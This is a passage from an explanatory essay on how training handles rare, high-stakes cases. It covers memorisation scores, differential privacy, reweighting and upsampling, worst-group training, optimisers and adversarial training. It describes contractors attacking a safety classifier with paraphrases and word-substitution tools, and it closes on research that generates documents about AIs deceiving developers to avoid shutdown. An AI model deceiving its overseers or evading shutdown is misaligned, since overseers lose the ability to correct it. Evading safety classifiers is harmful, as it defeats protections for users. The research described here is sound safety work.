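Here $S$ is the training data, $h$ is the trained model, and $S \setminus i$ is the data without example $i$. A blurry photograph has a score of 0.75 if models label it correctly 95% of the time when they have trained on it and 20% of the time when they haven't.

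Computing this directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with thousands. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so any given example was in the training data of about 70% of the models and missing for the rest. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate for every example from the same set of models. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet.

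About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, but the difference was only about 0.8 points, even though they made up nearly a third of the training set.

Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of images in CIFAR-100 in which training on a memorised image made models much better at classifying a test image of the same class. Retraining without the memorised images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for almost all of the overall loss. This matches the theory's prediction that each memorised example helps a small group of similar cases and hardly anything else.

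In the pairs with the strongest benefit, the two images were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80% of the pairs had a weaker benefit, and their images looked very similar but mostly came from different sessions.

A similar, modest effect appears in text. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), removing the most memorised 30% of examples from a set of film-review sentences lowered accuracy by about 1.44 points.

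However, removing an example takes away everything a model could learn from it, not only the memorised label. These experiments therefore show that unusual examples are valuable, but not that rote storage makes them valuable. The score has the same ambiguity. Since models fit nearly all their training data, its first term is usually close to one, and the score mostly reflects how badly the other examples predict this one. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this objection and proposes measuring how well a network can predict random labels attached to its training images. The two measures didn't correlate on CIFAR-100. Nobody has drawn a clear line between memorising and generalising in language models either, according to *SoK* (2023), an overview of memorisation in these models.

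Feldman and Zhang took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and repeated their procedure on that layer alone. Only 38 examples scored above 0.25 for memorisation, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen network already placed its memorised images close to others of the same class, so a fresh last layer could label them without having seen them. A linear probe works much like that last layer. It may correctly classify an emergency the model memorised, even if the model would miss a new one, so researchers should test probes on text the model has never trained on.

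### Training that limits memorisation

If rare cases depend on memorisation, methods that restrict it should reduce accuracy most on those cases. The best-studied such method is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one training record can affect the result, so that it is hard to tell from the model whether a particular person's record was in the data. Changing one record may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and then adds random noise.

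Feldman proves that such a guarantee caps the memorisation score at $e^{\epsilon} - 1 + \delta$, which is about 0.11 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The table gives Feldman's calculations of how much a cap of 0.5 would increase error in a problem with ten labels and power-law frequencies.

| Training examples | Subpopulations | Lowest possible error | Error added by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
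| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the first two rows describe two groups of people in the same dataset, the smaller group loses more than twice as much under the cap. The third row shows that a group can also lose more because its cases are more varied, even if it supplies as much data.

Experiments agree with the direction of these predictions. Feldman cites a comparison in which differentially private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST but from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Feldman also cites Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell more for less well represented groups. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by how much each added to the variation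 within its class. Networks trained without privacy were about equally accurate on the most typical and the most unusual images, but those trained with DP-SGD did much worse on the unusual ones.

Zhang and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 8, at which Feldman's cap on the memorisation score is nearly 3,000. No score can exceed one, so the privacy guarantee did not rule out any memorisation, and the damage must have come from the practical effects of clipping and noise. Another possible explanation is therefore that a small group contributes fewer gradients, so the same noise drowns out more of its signal, whether the network would have stored single examples or learned something general about the group. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an effect of this kind for simple networks, where the error due to privacy shrinks as a group's share of the data grows. Private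 training clearly tends to hurt rare cases, but this is only partial evidence that memorisation normally protects them.

Developers face a practical difficulty because some of the most realistic examples of emergencies are in private conversations, the records that people most want to protect.

### From average accuracy to a particular danger

A safety case needs an argument that a model will handle particular dangers, but the theorem concerns total error and, like ordinary training, doesn't weight errors by their stakes. Suppose a model trains on $n$ = 1 billion examples, and each once-seen example it gets wrong adds about $0.4/n$ to its error rate. It could then get 2.5 million once-seen examples wrong, including all the dangerous ones, and still be within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. The case for memorising the dangerous examples would be much stronger if training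 weighted each error by its stakes.

The theorem also describes what a nearly optimal learner must do, and nobody knows how close any language model is to optimal. Without an estimate of the lowest possible error in predicting text, we can't work out from a model's accuracy how much of the tail it has stored. The theorem doesn't guarantee success either, because, as *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) points out, Feldman gives only a lower bound on error. In the power-law example, even the ideal learner gets 15% of new cases wrong, all of them from subpopulations that never appeared in its training data.

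The argument also doesn't cover very rare dangers. Feldman shows that if no subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$, ignoring all the examples seen only once barely increases the learner's error. The learner has reason to memorise because of the moderately rare cases, and it memorises the extremely rare ones only because it can't tell them from the moderately rare ones.

The most important condition is that members of a subpopulation resemble each other enough for what a model learns from one to carry over to the others. Feldman calls this property *coupling* and has to assume it for realistic data. The penalty for not fitting an example is multiplied by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures coupling. If learning one account of carbon monoxide poisoning makes a model only slightly more likely to recognise the next, $\lambda$ is small, and so is the benefit of memorising that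 account under the theorem. Feldman proves strong coupling for some simple methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training example, and argues that deep networks probably have it too.

A subpopulation in this sense depends on which cases the model represents as similar, so it needn't match any human category. Remembering a news report about a faulty boiler can help the model with the message about the dog that won't get up only if the model represents the two as similar.

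### A remembered instance and a general concept

How well a model generalises from one example therefore depends on the features it uses to store that example. *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) studies this with an artificial language of 150 words, divided equally among five hidden concepts such as "dairy" or "vegetable". Each category is defined by sequences of nine concepts, and each sentence replaces every concept in one of these sequences with a random word from that concept. In the hardest version, each of 1,000 categories has one common sequence, with several example sentences, and one rare sequence with a single example.

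To classify a new sentence from a rare sequence, a learner has to match it with its single training example, although the two often share no words in the same positions. Laurent and colleagues prove that, whatever features are chosen, a learner that fixes them in advance and copies the label of the nearest training sentence fails at least 98.4% of the time, averaged over all possible versions of the task. Each extra rare example lowers this bound by only 1.5 percentage points, so storing a few more doesn't help much. A neural network that learned its own features got 99.8% right with one rare example per category, because it had learned from the common sentences that butter and cheese are interchangeable and could apply this to the rare ones.

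This is the best support for the claim that one example can be enough, but learning from that example also depended on a network design that suited the task and on rare sentences that used the same words and concepts as the common ones. If recognising a danger requires a distinction that common text never does, such as between two mushrooms that most writers just call brown, the model may have no suitable feature in which to store the example.

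Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show how a model might also combine examples it memorised separately. They trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, with nines the rarest. A network that processed each digit separately could add combinations it had never seen, while one that took the three images as a single input did much worse. They then added symbols that each appeared exactly once in training. The network that processed each image separately could handle inputs containing two of these symbols, but only if it had memorised the training data. Addition is an easy case, though, because a nine adds nine whatever the other digits are, whereas a headache becomes alarming only alongside a newly lit boiler.

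Bolatov and colleagues describe a case where a model has to treat a rare group separately. If film reviews are placed on a line by how many more positive than negative phrases they contain, most bad reviews might be at −1, good ones at +1, and a few sarcastic bad reviews, full of praise, at +3. A linear classifier can make only one cut, so it gets the sarcastic reviews wrong. If half of all reviews are bad and a tenth of those are sarcastic, its error can't fall below about 5%, however far apart the groups are. A linear probe that detects emergencies by how distressed a message sounds would fail in the same way on someone in an emergency who has become unusually calm.

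Bolatov and colleagues call it memorisation when a classifier avoids this limit by giving the sarcastic reviews their own cluster. But in their standard simulation, about 350 of the 7,000 training examples belong to the rare group, and the classifier is set to use three clusters. It learns a general description of the group and could discard the individual examples. On real film reviews, a small language model did better with all its layers trained than with only the last layer trained, and the gap narrowed slightly as the researchers removed the most memorised examples. This fits their theory but doesn't show what the fully trained model had stored.

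An example can therefore have a high memorisation score whether the model has remembered one instance or learned a general concept. In Laurent and colleagues' language, a network would probably fail on a rare sequence without its single example, so that example should score highly, yet it helps with every sentence the sequence can generate. A near-duplicate photograph in CIFAR-100 may score just as highly and help with only one test image. The two cases differ in how many different new cases the example improves. By that standard, the strong effects that Feldman and Zhang found look mostly like remembered instances. Of the 1,462 ImageNet test images that depended heavily on a memorised training image, 1,298 depended on only one, and most of the training images involved had a strong effect on only one test image. To show that an example of a danger helps as broadly as one in Laurent and colleagues'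 language, developers would have to train a model with and without it and compare the results on messages that describe the danger in quite different words.

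## The view that training should give rare cases more weight

Ordinary training counts a missed emergency no more than an equally unlikely mistake in a recipe, however many emergencies a model sees and however well it stores them. On the reweighting view, this is the problem developers should fix. The text they have collected already contains some real emergencies, described by the people who had them. Newly written examples might be unrealistic or wrong, whereas reweighting changes only how much the existing text counts. Someone has to judge the stakes anyway, and expressing that judgement as a numerical weight lets others inspect and dispute it.

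### From average loss to expected harm

The ordinary objective adds up the loss on each kind of case, $L_k$, multiplied by that kind's share of the data, $p_k$. *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on chosen examples by a further number, $w_k$:

$$L_w = \sum_k w_k\, p_k\, L_k$$

If $L_k$ were the share of cases of kind $k$ that the model gets wrong, and a developer set each weight to the harm done by one such error, so that $w_k = s_k$, the sum would be exactly the expected harm per case. Real training uses the log loss because a count of errors gives no gradient. For a yes-or-no judgement, a model that gives the right answer a probability below one half has a log loss of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Expected harm therefore can't exceed about 1.44 times the weighted loss, and training that lowers the weighted loss also lowers this upper bound.

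Minimising a weighted loss is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss on a different mix of data, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues note in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In the new mix, each example's probability is proportional to its old probability times its weight. If ten in every million conversations are emergencies, weighting them by a harm ratio of 100,000 would make them half of the new mix. A ratio of 1,000 would make them about 1%.

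Weights would also change the other views' predictions. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, a weight of 1,000 would move a skill that helps once in a million samples from about 33,000th place in the learning order to about 57th, if the data contained enough examples of it. In Feldman's theory, the loss from ignoring an example seen only once would grow in proportion to its stakes, so memorising even a very rare danger could be worthwhile.

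Weights can distort a model's predictions, however. Suppose that one in 100 messages with a certain wording comes from someone in danger, and that a developer gives the dangerous ones a weight of 99. The weighted loss is then lowest when the model puts the probability of danger at 50%. In general, a true probability $p$ becomes $q$, where

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln w$$

and $\ln 99$ is about 4.6. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) makes a related point, that with unlimited data equal weights are best because they lead to the true distribution. A model that had learned the correct 1% could make the same decisions without any weights if its developer set the alarm to go off at 1% instead of 50%.

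If the weight depends only on the message and not on the right answer, the ideal predictions don't change, because every possible answer to that message gets the same weight. Either way, weights help most where a model hasn't learned the right probabilities because it lacked the capacity or the training time. According to the frequency view, rare dangers are cases of this kind.

### Weights, copies and the worst group

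Developers can produce the same mix by *upsampling*, which means showing the chosen examples more often. On average, upweighting and upsampling push a model in the same direction, but upweighting is noisier, because each training step uses only a small batch. Suppose emergencies are ten in a million messages and a developer wants them to count for half of the total. With upweighting, a batch of 1,000 messages contains an emergency only about once in 100 steps, and that one message then counts 50,000 times as much as usual. With upsampling, every batch contains about 500 emergencies. If all examples have gradients of similar size, and $q_k$ is the share that the developer wants for kind $k$, upweighting multiplies the average squared gradient of a single example by

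$$\sum_k \frac{q_k^2}{p_k}$$

which is about 25,000 in this case. Upsampling leaves it at one.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove that upweighting never has lower variance than upsampling. They then trained a model to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and into Romanian, with 600,000. The variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with upweighting and 0.62 with upsampling. The upsampled model learned faster, but both eventually reached the same loss on held-out text. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) also uses variance to explain why upsampling tends to be more stable.

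The drawback of upsampling is that the model sees the same examples many times. If a billion messages include 10,000 emergencies, a training run of the same length in which emergencies make up half the messages has to show each one 50,000 times. In a second language pair, French and Romanian, Li and colleagues found that heavy upsampling made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. Their remedy is to upsample heavily at first and return to natural proportions later. In a test with eight languages, this raised the translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations) by 3.1 points for the languages with the least data and lowered it by 0.2 points for those with the most.

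A fixed weight has to be right in advance. *Worst-group training* instead adjusts the weights as it goes, to minimise the loss of whichever group of examples is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it exponentially with the group's current loss, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The researchers found this steadier than an earlier version that switched to the worst group at each step. If every batch draws equally from $m$ groups, the changing weights can multiply the average squared gradient by at most $m$, so worst-group training avoids the extreme noise that a large fixed weight causes.

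They tested it on three datasets in which a cue usually gives the right answer but sometimes misleads. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, has few blond men. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

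| Dataset | Ordinary training | Groups sampled equally | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. Equal sampling failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little. But Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that simple balancing generally matched the specialised methods on benchmarks of this kind. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between finished models than for training them, so a developer would need labelled emergencies for testing, whichever training method they used.

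Worst-group training also ignores stakes. The group with the highest loss might be random serial numbers, which no model can predict and where errors harm nobody. A developer could instead minimise the largest stakes-weighted loss, $s_g L_g$, but would then have to estimate the stakes again.

### Why the weights fade

The main objection is that the weights may stop mattering as training goes on. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. The weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs a network labelled as dogs. After enough epochs (passes through the training data), most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. For an average test photograph,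 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, with nine runs pooled for each weight. Among networks that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed. In a small replication, Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, found that the effect had disappeared by about epoch 230.

The shape of the log loss explains this. Let $m$ be an example's *margin*, meaning the log-odds that the model gives to the right answer. Once $m$ is more than a few units, the weighted loss is

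$$w \ln(1+e^{-m}) \;\approx\; w\,e^{-m} \;=\; e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the example's margin. This is a large change when margins are around 5, but it matters less as they grow. Once a network gets every training example right, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its outputs, which keeps increasing the margins.

To see what happens to the decision boundary, put one dangerous case at $+1$ on a line and one harmless case at $-1$. The classifier's output at position $x$ is $R(x-b)$, where $b$ is the boundary and $R$ is how steeply the output rises. For a given $R$, the weighted loss is lowest at

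$$b \approx -\frac{\ln w}{2R}$$

With a weight of 99, the boundary is at about $-0.46$ when $R$ is 5, so the classifier classifies most of the space between the two cases as dangerous. When $R$ is 50, the boundary is at $-0.046$, almost where it would be without the extra weight.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that a linear classifier that can separate its training data approaches the same boundary whatever the weights, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. The difference from that boundary shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. After a million steps $\ln t$ is about 14, and 4.6 isn't negligible beside 14. The theorem therefore guarantees that the effect of the weights will eventually fade, but not that it will fade within a realistic training run.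 The experiments with cats and dogs are better evidence that it does.

Duplicating examples has the same problem as weighting them, because a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating the example that many times. Repetition doesn't change which examples are nearest the boundary. Removing examples can, and Byrd and Lipton found that discarding part of one class had a lasting effect where weights did not. By the same reasoning, adding new and different emergencies can move the boundary permanently.

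Worst-group training has the same weakness. When Sagawa and colleagues let their networks fit the CelebA training data completely, accuracy on the worst group was nearly 100% on the training data but 41.1% on the test data, whether or not they used worst-group training. The training loss was already close to zero for every group, so reweighting the groups could change almost nothing.

### Ways to keep the weights working

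If growing margins make the weights lose their effect, developers can stop the margins from growing. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, which keeps $R$ finite. When Sagawa and colleagues used a much stronger penalty than usual on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with worst-group training, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. The penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, the only text dataset of the three. Early stopping, which ends training before the network fits everything, helped worst-group training on all three datasets and raised its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.4% to 77.7%.

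Byrd and Lipton also found that an L2 penalty restores some of the effect, but they object that a weight's effect then depends on the strength of the penalty. In the example on the line, the penalty determines $R$, and $R$ determines how far a weight of 99 moves the boundary. A developer who chose 99 because an error does 99 times the harm has no obvious way to choose the matching penalty. Dropout, another common method against overfitting, randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It didn't restore the effect.

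*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) avoids this dependence by using a loss that falls off like $1/m^\alpha$ for large margins instead of exponentially. When $\alpha$ is 1, a weight of 99 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 99, and a constant factor matters just as much when margins are large. With this loss, the boundary in the example settles at about $-0.82$ however large $R$ becomes. On two image datasets, with networks trained until they fitted all the training data, this loss beat the weighted log loss by up to nine percentage points.

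Their theory also implies that the weights should be surprisingly large. If common cases outnumber rare ones by $\tau$ to 1, the rare cases need a weight of about $\tau^3$ for the model to do equally well on both, so the weights would no longer reflect harm alone. Another drawback for language models is that developers would give up a loss that is minimized by predicting the true probability of each next token.

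### What the last layer reveals

Retraining only a network's last layer can give rare cases more weight with little computation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, freeze all the other layers, and retrain the last one on a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common. This can only work if the frozen layers already contain the features needed to classify the rare group correctly.

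They checked this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey.

| Training images in which bird and background match | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained without any images of waterbirds on land still learned to recognise waterbirds about as well as one trained on balanced data, but its last layer relied too heavily on the background. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which could be where they learned to recognise birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks trained from scratch on images, each with an easy cue in one half and a harder cue in the other. Some of these networks misclassified every example in the worst group, yet a linear probe could still recover the harder cue from their activations. The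 exception was when the easy cue always matched the correct label in training and the other cue was much harder to learn.

Results with rare classes support the same conclusion. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks on datasets that included a version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 photographs per class. Training on the natural proportions produced the most useful features, and rebalancing only the classifier was enough to beat more elaborate methods. Part of the problem was that classes with fewer photographs tended to have shorter weight vectors in the last layer, and so got lower scores. Rescaling those vectors helped without further training.

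Later work suggests that balanced data matters more than the choice of layer. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports nearly the same worst-group accuracy whether or not the first stage of training balanced the classes. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), retraining the last layer helps significantly only when the retraining data is better balanced than the original data, and training the whole network on equally balanced data does about as well.

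These results suggest that rare cases don't always get poor representations, and that developers can often apply the weights at the end, with little extra computation. But a waterbird on land is a rare combination of two common things, and the 56 images of it make up more than 1% of the 4,795 in the dataset, over a thousand times the share of emergencies in the opening example. Kang and colleagues' models could also use features learned from common classes, such as fur and wheels, to recognize rare ones. A headache alongside a newly lit boiler might also be a rare combination of common things. But retraining the last layer can't supply a feature that the network never learned, and the network might never learn the feature that distinguishes the two brown mushrooms.

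### Models that read most text once

The fading argument depends on the model fitting its training data perfectly, which language models don't do in pretraining. They see most of the text only once, and text is unpredictable. Dozens of words could reasonably follow "I feel", so even an ideal model has a loss well above zero, and its margins shouldn't grow past their best value. For linear classifiers on data that can't be separated, Xu and colleagues prove that the weights on training examples determine where training ends up. These weights should therefore keep much of their effect in pretraining, though this extrapolates from linear classifiers to networks with billions of parameters.

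In the same theory, Xu and colleagues divide the data into a part the classifier can separate and a part it can't, and the effect of the weights still fades on the separable part. In text, that part might consist of nearly certain tokens, such as the end of a famous quotation. On the other hand, weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, acts much like an L2 penalty. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes weight decay as standard in pretraining, where it keeps parameter sizes stable.

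The objection applies more to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, because developers often go through the data several times. Even then, training may end before the effect of the weights fades. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs (passes through the data) to settle, whereas developers usually stop after three or four.

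A direct test would pretrain the same language model with and without extra weight on a rare kind of text and track the difference through a single pass over the data. Nobody seems to have published one. Recent work on weighting in language models mostly aims at better overall performance. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and colleagues that speeds up learning by giving more weight to examples with a higher loss. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) uses a second model to set the weights, and the kinds of examples it weights most heavily change during training. Weights evidently can affect a language model in practice, but a high loss is a poor guide to stakes, since text with a typing error can have a higher loss than a message asking for urgent help.

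### The optimiser as a hidden weight

The *optimiser*, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, also affects how much weight training gives rare cases, even though this weighting isn't written into the loss. Models learn rare cases faster with some optimisers than with others.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model GPT-2 and grouped its loss by how common the next token was. With plain gradient descent, the loss on rare tokens hardly fell. With Adam, which has long been the usual choice for language models, the loss fell for every group. They produced the same gap between the two methods in image classifiers by making some classes rare. The gap remained when every step used all the data, so noise from small batches isn't the cause.

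Their simplest model of the problem gives each class $k$, with frequency $\pi_k$, its own parameter, which should reach zero. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ multiplies that parameter by $1-\alpha\pi_k$ at each step. The step size can't be much larger than one divided by the highest frequency, or the most common class's parameter becomes unstable. If that class makes up a tenth of the data, the limit is about 10. At that step size, the common class's parameter reaches zero in one step, while the parameter for a class with a frequency of one in a million takes about 69,000 steps to get halfway.

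Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. A rare class has small gradients, so this division cancels the effect of the class's frequency, much as a weight of $1/\pi_k$ would. In a slightly richer model, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on class $k$ falls in proportion to $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient descent. Under a simplified form of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on the frequency. Upweighting rare classes also helped gradient descent, as this explanation predicts.

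A newer optimiser, Muon, evens things out further. It treats the gradient of a whole matrix of parameters as a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Common facts tend to produce the directions with large strengths $\sigma_i$, and Muon sets every strength to one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon matched Adam on the people who appeared often and did much better on those who appeared rarely. The benefit came almost entirely from the parts of the network thought to store facts.

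They also prove a result about a one-layer memory that holds $K$ facts, some common and some rare. When the best-learned fact reaches a probability of $1-\epsilon$, Muon brings the worst-learned one to at least

$$1-\epsilon\left(1+O\!\left(\tfrac{\ln K}{K}\right)\right)$$

which is almost the same. Under gradient descent, the worst-learned fact's probability falls towards zero as $K$ grows. Under simplified Adam, the result depends on how the model encodes the facts, and can be as even as Muon's or nearly as uneven as gradient descent's.

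The proof assumes that all the facts have directions at right angles, so the memory needs at least as many dimensions as facts. This excludes superposition, the frequency view's main reason for expecting trouble. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that the average angle between 3,000 facts in a Llama model is close to 90 degrees. However, that average could hide a few pairs that overlap badly, and one bad overlap between a rare danger and a common concept is enough to cause false alarms.

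Muon's advantage may also be mostly speed. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a linear model, an idealised Muon learns common and rare components at the same rate, while gradient descent learns the common ones first, but both reach the same solution. In the paper's image experiments, Muon's lead on rare groups was largest early in training. That early lead may be what matters for a language model whose training stops after one pass through its text. *HTMuon* (2026) argues that giving directions equal strength can also make Muon overemphasise those that are mostly noise, and it improves on Muon by making the strengths less equal.

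Neither optimiser adjusts for stakes, so both help with local holidays as much as with gas leaks. Adam may even cancel part of an explicit weight. Suppose a parameter affects only one kind of emergency. A weight of 99 multiplies its gradient by 99, but Adam divides by the gradient's recent size, which is also 99 times larger, so the step is the same. If this reasoning holds in real models, weighting an emergency under Adam mainly changes the updates to parameters that the emergency shares with more common material.

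## The view that rare cases should be made or found and then trained on

Reweighting a dataset only changes how much its existing examples count in training. If none of them is a message from a family unknowingly breathing carbon monoxide, reweighting won't teach the model to recognise such a message. Supporters of targeted training therefore argue that developers should find, provoke or write such cases and train on them directly.

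The best argument for making or finding rare cases is that it reduces how much people have to read. Nobody can read every message that a chatbot receives, but people can read tens of thousands of well-chosen ones. Suppose ten messages in every million are emergencies and a developer wants a thousand of them. Reading at random would take 100 million messages. A crude filter that flags 1% of messages and catches 90% of emergencies would cut that to about 1.1 million, although the emergencies it misses are probably the unusual ones. If people wrote the emergency messages from scratch, there would be only a thousand to read.

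The approach also depends little on which theory of how models learn is right. If models represent only what appears often in their training data, the new cases supply the missing examples. If a few examples are enough, developers need to write only a few. If the effect of giving rare examples extra weight fades during training, new and different cases can still change a model's decision boundary permanently.

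### Searching for failures

*Adversarial training* means finding inputs that a model handles badly and then training on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a task simple enough for almost anyone to judge. A language model received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody gets hurt. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold. Letting through a sentence with an injury counted as a catastrophe.

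The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled passages of fan fiction, about 10% of which described an injury. Contractors then attacked it in three rounds:

- They wrote passages by hand that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored as safe.
- GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
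- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

The researchers trained a new classifier after each round. Paraphrasing produced the most training examples (12,514), but labellers found an injury in only 21% of them. The tool produced 4,904 examples, and 62% of them contained an injury, so it supplied more real failures (about 3,000) than paraphrasing (about 2,600). Writing examples by hand supplied about 700.

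Training on these examples made the classifier harder to fool. The average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. The remaining failures also tended to be less serious, with injuries implied rather than described. But at 26 minutes each, a contractor could still find about 18 failures in a working day.

On ordinary stories, Ziegler and colleagues found no change. The first and last classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, which left little room for improvement and too few misses to measure any. Misses were this low partly because the threshold was so strict that the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This did little damage in story writing, where the system could propose another sentence, and raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. But a chatbot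 that treated a quarter of harmless messages as emergencies would be very annoying to use.

Language models can now do much of the attacking. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, use them to look for the opposite error, harmless requests that a safety model flags as dangerous. Google's Gemini rewrites a request to make it look more dangerous until the safety model flags it, then judges whether the request has become harmful. If it has, Gemini tones it down and tries again. If it hasn't, Gemini writes a helpful answer, and the request and answer go into the training data.

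*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how to produce a rare failure without any attack. The team found internal features that become much more active when a language model gets stuck repeating the same text, which happens occasionally. Pushing the model's activations in the directions of those features makes a normal answer repetitive too. During reinforcement learning, where a model produces several answers to a question and training favours the better ones, the team adds one of these repetitive answers to each group as a bad example. An earlier attempt to steer the model towards good answers had gone badly, because steering can't produce correct reasoning over several steps. A bad example doesn't need to be fluent, since the model only has to learn to avoid it. The method works for a known fault in a model's output, but it can't produce an unfamiliar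 situation, such as the message about headaches and the dog that won't get up.

### Writing documents

Developers can also add written cases earlier, during pretraining or *midtraining*, before a model has learned to be an assistant. Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and continues training the model on document-style text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to situations in which an AI system could benefit from acting against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them to avoid a shutdown. Ordinary text contains many stories about AI systems that misbehave in such situations, but few about systems that behave well.

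The researchers started with 2,671 scenarios that Claude had written from essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI risk. Each scenario offered one aligned choice, meaning one that developers would want, and one misaligned choice. Other language models turned every scenario into about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the aligned choice and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters, lecture transcripts and film summaries, and most explained why the AI had chosen as it did. Together, the two sets contained 14.9 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens.

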